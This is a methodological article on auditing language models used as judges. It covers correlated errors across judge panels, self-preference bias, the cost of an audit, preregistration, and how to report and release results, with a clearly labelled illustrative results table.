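Agreement between judges is strong evidence that they are right if their mistakes are independent. Two judges that each pick the better response on 70% of items will agree on 58% of items (0.7² + 0.3²), and when they agree, they will be right 84% of the time (0.49 ÷ 0.58). If five such judges all agree, they will be right almost 99% of the time. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) argued for panels of this kind in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. Across six datasets, their panel of smaller models from separate families did better than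 a single large judge, showed less bias towards its members' own models, and cost less than a seventh as much.

### Four hypotheses about agreement

Han and Kim tested the check directly on their Chatbot Arena comparisons, with judges from three providers. They fixed four hypotheses, the prompt and the analysis code before requesting the main verdicts, but dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some of the results.

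| Hypothesis | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judges differ from voters on single comparisons but rank the systems much as voters do | Median kappa below 0.6, median Kendall's tau above 0.8 | Not supported: 0.22 and 0.67 |
| Conclusions shared by two providers' judges match the voters' conclusions more often | Gain above zero | Supported: +0.10 |
| A judge needs at most twice as many verdicts as votes to reach the voters' conclusion | Median ratio of 2 or less | True of four judges out of five |
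| Judges contradict the same votes more often than independent errors would | Excess above zero | Supported: 15.8% against 3.5% |

In the first result, errors on single items largely cancelled out in the ranking for two judges (tau of 0.89) but not for GPT-6 Luna (0.17). This contradicts a common defence of judge models, that such errors cancel out. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 matched the voters less well than the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, possibly because larger models give more weight to correctness than casual voters do.

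Han and Kim tested the second hypothesis with the three low-cost judges, one per provider. A judge reached a conclusion about two systems if one of them won significantly more than half the time. The voters reached a conclusion on 23 of the 33 pairs of systems.

| Source | Conclusions on the 23 pairs | Same as the voters' |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
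| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Majority of all five judges | 21 | 20 |

*Precision* here is the share of a judge's conclusions that match the voters'. It averages 0.80 for the three single judges and 0.90 for the three pairs, a gain of 0.10. All of that gain comes from Luna. Pairing Haiku with Flash-Lite did not raise precision, because each reached only one wrong conclusion and it was the same one.

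The benefit therefore depends on which judge a team started with. A team that started with Luna and added Haiku would have dropped six of its seven wrong conclusions. A team that started with Haiku and added Luna would have lost 15 of its 22 correct conclusions and kept its one wrong conclusion. Without human labels, neither team could tell whether adding the second judge had helped. Both judges ran with reasoning off. If Luna depends on reasoning more than Haiku does, a different setting might have removed the effect.

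### Shared bias or noisy votes?

In the fourth result, all three low-cost judges contradicted the voter on 15.8% of the 2,351 comparisons where they all picked a winner. That is more than four times the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. A shared bias could explain the difference, but so could unusual votes, because each comparison had only one vote. When a voter picks the response that most people would reject, every good judge contradicts that vote.

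A small calculation shows how far this could go. Let *e* be the share of comparisons on which a single vote goes against the majority of voters, and let three equally good judges each match the majority with probability *q*, making their errors independently. All three contradict the vote with probability

$$e\,q^3 + (1-e)(1-q)^3$$

This is 15.6% when *e* is 25% and *q* is 85%. Each judge then contradicts the vote 32.5% of the time, so a researcher who assumed independence would expect 3.4%. These figures almost exactly match the published ones, even though the calculation includes no bias.

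If *e* is only 10%, judges with the same individual disagreement rates would jointly contradict about 6% of votes, and shared errors would have to explain the remaining joint contradictions. If *e* is 25%, two voters would agree on 62% of comparisons. That is low but possible for anonymous visitors to a website, and collecting a second vote on a few hundred comparisons would narrow the range of *e* considerably. Han and Kim found two signs of noise in the votes. The three judges shared only one wrong conclusion about whole systems, where the noise in single votes averages out, and they jointly contradicted voters less often when the voters clearly preferred one system.

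Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, ran a similar test with more judges. For *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (2026), it had twelve models judge 1,460 English comparisons from that year. As in Han and Kim's study, the judges agreed with one another far more often than with the voter. Even when all twelve chose the same response, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. That figure may count a voter's tie as a disagreement. If it does, and ties were as common as in Han and Kim's data (27%), then voters who picked a winner sided with the twelve judges about 83% of the time.

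### Nine judges that count as two

Many votes per item remove most of this ambiguity. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used three collections in which each item had labels from 100 people. In two of them, MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, the task is to choose which of two explanations better fits a story. Nine judges from seven companies labelled 1,000 items from each collection, and Kohli repeated the test on RewardBench.

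To express how much the judges' errors overlap, Kohli applied the correction for clustered items to judges. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. On RewardBench ρ was 0.44, so nine judges counted as 9 ÷ 4.52 = 1.99.

| Collection | Correlation of errors | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority | Accuracy of the best judge |
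|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.3 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Adding more judges of the same kind barely helps, since *n*<sub>eff</sub> cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.3 on RewardBench. Asking the judges to reason before answering made the problem slightly worse on MNLI, raising the correlation to 0.46.

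Correlation also makes a second provider's judge a weaker check. For the two judges with 70% accuracy, a correlation of 0.44 raises the chance that both are wrong from 9% to 18%. They agree on 76% of items, and when they agree they are right 76% of the time. That is six points better than one judge alone, compared with fourteen points better (84%) if the judges were independent.

Agreement is still some evidence that the judges are right. On MNLI, the majority verdict was right on 91% of the 319 items where all nine judges agreed and on 63% of the others. But all nine were wrong on the remaining 9% of the unanimous items, and nine equally accurate judges with independent errors would almost never all be wrong together.

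Some items are hard for everyone, which would produce correlated errors even without a common bias. Kohli tested this explanation by shuffling each judge's errors among items on which people had disagreed to a similar degree. The correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so items being ambiguous to people can't be its main cause. The test doesn't rule out items that people find easy and every current model finds hard, but these harm someone who relies on a panel of current models as much as a common bias would.

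### Does a different provider help?

In Kohli's MNLI test, judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.44 for the two pairs from the same company. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven companies lowered the effective number of votes to 1.9.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found a larger difference. Its 21 judge configurations had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Some configurations apparently differed only in their prompt, which would raise the within-family figure. On this evidence, a judge from another company is a better second opinion than the same model with a new prompt, but still far from independent.

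The 21 configurations counted as about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel outperformed every member, while Kohli's panels did worse than their best member on three of four collections. Whether a panel beats its best member depends on how equal the judges are, as well as on the number of effective votes. Three independent judges with 80% accuracy reach 90% by majority vote. If their accuracies are 90%, 70% and 70%, the majority reaches only 87%, and the best judge would do better alone. Weighting the votes can't easily fix this. In Kohli's tests, stable methods for combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve, even when they used the correct labels to set the weights. An auditor needs labelled items to find the best judge, and can use the same items to check whether a panel beats it.

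### When a model agrees with itself

Teams also treat repetition as a sign of confidence and trust an answer that a model gives nearly every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 students on a graduate course. Each student asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family the same questions 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice science test, and AIME, a mathematics competition.

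The more often a model repeated its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be right, but the correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59. The full GPT-4.1 model was the most consistent, but its consistency helped least in identifying right answers. On 77% of GPQA questions, at least 80% of its answers agreed. Keeping only those questions lowered the error rate of its majority answer from 52% to 48%. For the smaller GPT-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning, the same filter lowered the error rate from 42% to 28%.

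These models answered questions rather than judging answers, and the main study covers one company. In an exploratory check, GPT and Claude models also picked the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, at least among the smaller models.

### Measuring preference for a judge's own provider

Agreement can mislead because of the overlap between judges, and also because a judge may favour systems from its own company, which is the bias that a second provider is supposed to catch. Measuring this bias by how often a judge picks its own provider's responses confuses bias with quality, as Chen, Wang and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Surface*. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that, in a test of medical answers, Claude Opus ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors. Outside judges also ranked Opus first, so its preference may be largely deserved.

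An auditor can control for quality, as voters see it, by checking the judge's choices against human votes on the same comparisons. The table shows Han and Kim's full results from this method. A positive number means the judge favoured a provider's systems more than the voters did.

| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba | Own provider minus the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
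| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.10 | +0.08 | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.19 | +0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.07 | +0.09 | 0.00 | −0.15 | −0.17 | +0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.10 | +0.13 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.14 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.25 | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.11 | +0.16 | +0.13 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.19 |

Only Luna's value in the last column could be zero, and Luna's strongest preference was for Anthropic, a competitor. Haiku and Flash-Lite come from different companies but have nearly the same profile. This fits their shared conclusions and suggests that a preference for their own company's models explains little here.

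All five judges also marked down the systems from Mistral and Alibaba. That inflates the last column for any judge whose provider is not one of those two, because the column subtracts the scores of the other providers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, propose a comparison that avoids this problem. They had judges from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare responses from the same four families, in 9,312 judgments. If *P*(*j*, *c*) is the average score that judge family *j* gives to candidate family *c*, the preference of family *f* for itself is

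$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \ne f} P(j,f)$$

A family's self-preference is the score its judge gives its own responses minus the score the other judges give those same responses. Qwen's judge gave Qwen 0.620 and the other judges gave it 0.544, a preference of 0.076. Yi's preference was also 0.076, since its judge gave it 0.497 and the others gave it 0.421. Gemma's was 0.084 and Llama's 0.034, so all four judges favoured their own family. Comparing each judge's score for its own family with its scores for the other families would have given Qwen 0.160 and Yi −0.004, because Qwen wrote the best responses and Yi the worst.

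When the same calculation on Han and Kim's table uses only judges from other companies for comparison, Opus's preference for its own provider falls from 0.17 to 0.03, Sonnet's from 0.13 to zero, and Flash-Lite's from 0.19 to 0.11. Haiku's becomes −0.17 and Luna's −0.13. The Anthropic figures are fragile because the only outside judges are Luna and Flash-Lite, which differ by 0.36 on Anthropic's systems. An auditor measuring this bias needs several outside judges, because otherwise the result for one company's judge will mostly reflect which outside judges it is compared with.

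The comparison needs no human votes, but it shows only that judges differ, and the outside judges could be the biased ones. Awuni and colleagues therefore added human labels for part of their data, and the effect did not shrink. They also found that judges preferred text they could predict well, and controlling for this reduced the family effect by 61%. That doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, but if it does, judges could also favour other companies' models that write in a familiar style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, 2026) reports that judges also favour models trained on data from a model related to the judge.

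Arena compared the twelve judges with human votes and found that most favoured their own responses and those of sibling models. Its headline figure is that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do, but ties could inflate this ratio. If voters call 27% of comparisons a tie and split the rest evenly, they choose each response 36.5% of the time. An unbiased judge that never declares a tie chooses each response 50% of the time, which is 37% more often than the voters do.

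On Arena Hard, a set of difficult requests, *UDA* (2025) found that some models rated their own answers lower than other judges did, by as much as 38%, and some rated them higher, by as much as 90%.

### How many human labels can a judge save?

Han and Kim report that Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in 2025 that if a judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, correcting its bias with human labels can at most halve the number of labels needed. Suppose a system succeeds on 90% of requests and the judge is right in 90% of its verdicts. In the best case, the judge catches every failure but wrongly flags an equal number of sound responses, so half of its flags are false. The squared correlation between its flags and the real failures is then 0.44. Even with unlimited verdicts, a method such as PPI++ would need about 560 human labels to match the precision of 1,000 human labels without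 the judge.

The limit is strictest for the newest and strongest systems, because no judge is clearly better than they are. A panel of judges faces the same limit unless its combined verdict is more accurate than the system being judged.

In their third test, Han and Kim drew samples of 25, 50 or 100 verdicts per pair of systems to find the smallest size at which at least 95% of the samples gave the voters' conclusion. For Haiku and Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts were enough on 22 of 23 pairs, while human votes needed 50 or more on eight pairs, so these judges were less noisy than single voters. Sonnet didn't reach 95% at any of these sizes on 6 of the 23 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16. On most of those pairs, the judge either favored the other system or favored the two almost equally, so collecting more of its verdicts would only have made its disagreement with the voters more certain.

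## What does a complete audit look like, from pilot to published table?

More verdicts cannot correct a judge's bias, so an auditor should not spend the whole budget on items. An example audit has 12 judges from five providers. The judges compare responses from nine systems, two at a time, and every item has at least one human vote.

| Part | Per judge | Calls for 12 judges | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
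| Main run | 1,500 items in both orders | 36,000 | Does the judge match the votes, and does order matter? |
| Repeats | 200 items in both orders, four more times | 19,200 | How much do verdicts vary by chance? |
| Wordings | 300 items in both orders, three further wordings | 21,600 | Does the result depend on the prompt? |
| Anchor set | 100 items in ten time windows | 12,000 | Did the judge change during the audit? |
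| Total | 7,400 calls | 88,800 | |

The auditor draws the 300 reworded items at random from the 1,500, and the 200 repeated items from those 300. This lets the auditor measure both noise and the effect of wording on the same 200 items. The anchor items come from outside the 1,500 because they stay in use after the audit.

If exactly one of two judges is right on 12% of the items, the difference between their agreement rates has a standard error of 0.9 points. With 66 pairs of judges to compare, a difference has to reach about 2.9 points to count as significant. The design can therefore separate strong judges from weak ones, but not judges with similar agreement rates.

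Wording may add more uncertainty than the items do. With four wordings, a judge-by-wording effect as large as in the earlier example (4.3 points) adds a standard error of 3.0 points to a comparison of two judges. One extra run of the 200 items gives a usable estimate of repeat agreement, so the auditor could drop the other three and add two more wordings with the same 14,400 calls. That would lower the standard error from wording to 2.5 points.

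### What it costs

The largest test in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) averaged about 850 input tokens and 6 output tokens per call, with the judge returning only a verdict. Chatbot answers are often longer, and asking the judge for reasons adds output tokens, so a cautious budget is 1,500 input and 150 output tokens per call.

Norman and colleagues list the prices of their 21 judges in April 2026. Twelve of these models can stand in for the judges here: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-oss 120B from OpenAI, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash from Google, DeepSeek V3.2, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Their prices per million tokens add up to $19.11 for input and $102.28 for output, so the audit costs

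$$\frac{7{,}400 \times (1{,}500 \times 19.11 + 150 \times 102.28)}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 326 \text{ dollars}$$

Opus 4.6 accounts for $83 of the total and GPT-oss for about $2. If the judges reason first and produce 1,000 output tokens per call, the total rises to $969. The same formula works for newer models, using their prices.

The estimate comes to 0.37 cents per call. Han and Kim paid $157, which is 0.26 to 0.31 cents per response, depending on whether the $157 includes their development run. Sunkavalli paid about 0.42 cents. Han and Kim used 80% of their main calls for new items and the rest for repeats, leaving none for other wordings or an anchor set. They sent all requests through the providers' batch services, which cost less but let the provider decide when each request runs. That is acceptable for the main run, but not for an anchor check, where the time of each request must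 be known.

Human labels can cost more than the judges. At an assumed one dollar per vote, a single vote on each of the 1,500 items would cost more than four times as much as all 88,800 judge calls.

### Pilot, simulate, freeze, run

The pilot uses items that aren't in the main audit. Running 100 of them twice in each order takes 4,800 calls for 12 judges, or about $18 at the same prices. The auditor uses the pilot to measure how noisy each judge is, how often two judges differ, how many answers the parser can't read and how many tokens a call actually uses. A second human vote on the pilot items gives a rough ceiling for how often a judge can agree with humans.

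Next, the auditor checks how well any planned pass threshold would separate good judges from bad ones. Suppose that voters split 80 to 20 on every item, which again caps agreement with single votes at 80%. The auditor wants to accept a good judge, which sides with the majority on 90% of items, and reject a bad one, which does so on 75%. Their expected agreement with single votes is 74% and 65%, respectively. The table shows how often each judge would pass on 1,500 independent items. Because agreement here is a simple share, the binomial distribution gives these pass rates exactly, without simulation.

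| Required agreement | Always sides with the majority | Good judge | Bad judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| 70% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 75% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| 80% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every whole-number threshold from 67% to 72% meets the 90% and 10% limits that Zhu and Zhang set for sound and degraded judges. Meeting both limits takes about 180 items, and no threshold meets them with only 100. With these votes, no judge could pass a threshold of 85%, which an auditor without a pilot might well choose because GPT-4 reached that figure on MT-Bench.

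For kappa or a rank correlation, the auditor needs to run a simulation. It draws bootstrap samples of the planned size from the pilot items and counts how often the statistic passes the threshold. The simulation imitates a bad judge by reversing a fixed share of the verdicts. It should also test a judge that always picks the first response on close items.

Zhu and Zhang did not make this check before requiring 99 of 100 repeated rankings to stay the same. A judge with a true repeat agreement of 80% has about a five-in-a-billion chance of passing, and even one with a true rate of 98% would pass only 40% of the time. A later test cost about 3 yuan, less than half a US dollar, and showed how far the threshold was out of reach.

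A judge can also fail a reachable threshold because the sample is too small. Usami and colleagues showed judges the same response twice, so that only a tie was correct, and required the upper 95% confidence bound on the rate of non-ties to stay below 5%. With 102 pairs, that allows one non-tie. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b failed under one of two prompts because it picked a winner twice, an observed rate of 2%. A judge with a true rate of 2% would fail this test about 61% of the time with 102 pairs, but about 2% of the time with the 485 pairs that Usami and colleagues used for another judge.

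Before the main run, the auditor freezes the list of judges, the items, the prompts, the parser and the analysis code. The plan also has to cover how to handle ties, refusals and retries, and what to do if a judge is withdrawn. The auditor runs the frozen code on invented verdicts to check whether it can carry out every planned analysis.

### What the 2026 audits fixed in advance

Han and Kim made two changes to their frozen plan after seeing the results of the three Anthropic judges, and recorded both on October 6, 2026. They dropped the sixth judge, an open-weight model, because they had not opened an account with another host. They also changed the majority vote so that judges with a tie or a missing verdict abstain.

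The second change affects none of their hypotheses, but the first could have affected an important one. A fourth low-cost judge would have raised the number of cross-provider pairs from three to six, and the benefit of a second provider depended on a single poor judge. Nobody can tell which way the result would have moved. The plan also called for samples of 200 verdicts per pair of systems, but no pair had that many comparisons, which a test run of the code would have revealed.

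Sunkavalli's plan predicted that the judges would be as accurate as a trained rater, but did not specify on how many of the four English essay sets. The best judge beat the trained raters' benchmark on one set. Sunkavalli disclosed both possible readings and counted the prediction as failed. In an appendix, Sunkavalli numbers every later change that affected an analysis and states when it happened. Another 13,325 calls were for tests added after registration, which Sunkavalli labels exploratory.

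Zhu and Zhang set thresholds that could end the study, and both of their campaigns ended that way. They list 11 exclusions, with the reason for each and any limits on later use. They do not call the second campaign fully preregistered because they froze one of its stages only after seeing two development results.

Norman and colleagues recorded seven predictions on April 14, 2026, but only internally, and they explicitly don't claim to have preregistered the study. By their count, three predictions were fully confirmed, three were partly confirmed and one failed.

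When a prediction was recorded matters as much as where. One confirmed prediction was that at least one judge would combine high repeatability with strong position bias. The two judges that fit it, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had already been tested in the earlier phases, and the predictions drew on patterns from those phases. The finding stands, but it was not a successful forecast. The prediction that the gap between raw agreement and kappa would persist in the newest models was a real test, because those models had not yet been run.

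Registering the audit plan publicly gives it a date that the researchers do not control. If the plan has to stay confidential, the auditor can publish its hash before the first call and the text later.

### The results table

All the numbers in this table are invented. The letter in each judge's name stands for the provider.

| Judge | Kappa | Possible ranks | Repeat agreement | Flip rate | Kappa across four wordings | Tau of system ranking | Missing verdicts | Most anchor changes |
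|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.54 | 1–4 | 96% | 7% | 0.49–0.55 | 0.83 | 0.8% | 8% |
| M1 | 0.52 | 1–5 | 99% | 9% | 0.50–0.53 | 0.89 | 0% | 3% |
| K1 | 0.51 | 1–6 | 93% | 10% | 0.42–0.51 | 0.78 | 0% | 12% |
| L2 | 0.49 | 1–7 | 95% | 8% | 0.46–0.50 | 0.83 | 0.4% | 9% |
| N1 | 0.47 | 2–9 | 91% | 14% | 0.43–0.49 | 0.78 | 0% | 24% |
| M2 | 0.46 | 3–9 | 98% | 12% | 0.44–0.48 | 0.83 | 0% | 5% |
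| K2 | 0.45 | 4–10 | 94% | 13% | 0.41–0.46 | 0.72 | 0% | 11% |
| O1 | 0.43 | 5–10 | 90% | 16% | 0.39–0.46 | 0.72 | 1.9% | 15% |
| L3 | 0.42 | 5–10 | 97% | 11% | 0.38–0.43 | 0.89 | 0% | 6% |
| K3 | 0.40 | 7–11 | 92% | 17% | 0.37–0.44 | 0.67 | 0% | 13% |
| M3 | 0.35 | 10–11 | 99% | 24% | 0.34–0.37 | 0.61 | 0% | 3% |
| K4 | 0.27 | 12 | 88% | 27% | 0.22–0.33 | 0.44 | 0.1% | 18% |

Kappa measures how well a judge can replace a single voter on items like these. In the possible ranks, two judges count as different only if their kappas are at least 0.06 apart. L1 has the highest kappa, but any of the first four judges could be the best, so the data don't support naming L1 the winner.

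M3 almost never changes its verdict when the same request is repeated, but swapping the order changes it on 24% of items, so its verdicts depend heavily on order. K4's verdicts change about as often after a swap, but they also vary more between identical requests.

The range across wordings shows how much a judge's rank depends on the main prompt. K1 performs best with that prompt, but its kappa falls to 0.42 with another, which would put it among the weaker judges. M1 is a better choice for someone who plans to write a new prompt, because its kappa barely changes across wordings.

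L3 has a modest kappa, but by tau it ranks the nine systems as well as M1 does, with two of 36 pairs in the wrong order. But a different sample of items could easily reverse several pairs. Han and Kim found that with nine systems, tau alone could not distinguish a judge's systematic errors from random ones.

The last two columns give reasons to be cautious about the other results. O1 returned no usable verdict on 1.9% of requests, so its kappa depends on which requests those were. N1 normally changes 9% of its verdicts between runs but changed 24% of the anchor verdicts in one window. If fresh calls confirm the change, N1's row mixes two versions of the judge, and the auditor should report them separately.

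A table with one row per judge still hides weak spots. Usami and colleagues tested a Qwen judge that chose the better response in 80% of its verdicts under a strict prompt, but in only 38% on items about following precise instructions. The audit therefore needs a second table that breaks down agreement by item type and evaluated system.

The auditor should also publish each judge's counts of right, wrong, tied and unreadable verdicts, because how bad each kind of failure is depends on how the verdicts are used. In another test by Usami and colleagues, a neutral prompt gave 168 right verdicts, 35 wrong ones and one tie. A stricter prompt for the same judge gave 120 right verdicts, 16 wrong ones, 67 ties and one unreadable answer. If an unreadable answer is as bad as a wrong verdict, the stricter prompt is better only when a tie is less than about 27% as bad as a wrong verdict.

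### What to release

The verdicts matter most, because nobody can collect them again once a provider retires the model. Sunkavalli's complete set of Portuguese scores from Claude Sonnet 4 is already of this kind. A useful release contains:

- every raw answer with its parsed verdict, item, response order, wording, run number and time
- the requests as sent, or the prompt templates and item identifiers needed to rebuild them
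- the individual human votes, not only the majority
- settings, returned model names, token counts and costs
- the parser and the analysis code, with the versions of all software packages
- the plan, the list of later changes and the excluded runs

Privacy and licences can prevent a full release. Han and Kim published identifiers and verdicts but no conversation text, because the data came from real users. Sunkavalli could not redistribute the Hewlett essays, so the release contains the scores, the essay numbers and a script that restores the text from the original file. Zhu and Zhang withheld the raw answers from the public package but published their hashes, so anyone who later gets access can verify that the files are unchanged.

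Withholding raw answers makes an audit harder to check. Usami and colleagues rejected 211 of one judge's 612 answers because the judge had wrapped them in formatting marks, and they reported no performance results for that judge. Their public files do not contain the text of the answers, so outsiders cannot check the parser's decisions or see what a more tolerant parser would have found. Yang and colleagues treat parser status, fallback rules and intermediate verdicts as part of a judge's reliability.

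Before publication, the auditor can also check that each answer is paired with the right request. Han and Kim downloaded all 60,000 responses again, matched them to their requests by the provider's identifiers and found no mismatches.

### Published reporting guidance

Usami and colleagues, whose paper was subtitled *A Psychometric Datasheet for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* in an earlier version, define a judge as a combination of model weights, chat template, scoring guide, decoding settings, parser and server software. Any change makes it a new judge. For each judge, they want separate evidence that it gives readable answers, declares a tie between identical responses and picks the right response when there is one. They also want the auditor to specify how serious each kind of error is. Their tests provide little evidence of whether a judge will give the same verdict next week.

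Zhu and Zhang's 24-item checklist covers the identity of the model, the pilot, the thresholds, the rules for invalid answers, the log and the release. It is more useful for planning a run than the five steps by Norman and colleagues, but none of its items requires agreement with human labels, so an auditor could complete it for a judge that reliably gives wrong verdicts. The five steps do require that agreement, but they include much less detail on the record of the run.

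The NIST report by Keller and colleagues covers only the statistical analysis. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers an open-source package for a related approach. The package's models estimate evaluation results and the automated grader's quality together, and return a range of plausible values with their probabilities.

An auditor can use these documents together, describing the judge as Usami and colleagues do, planning and logging the run with Zhu and Zhang's checklist, and using the NIST report for the intervals. Zhu and Zhang also propose that the report list as "unmeasured" anything the auditor did not measure. This rule would improve most published audits.
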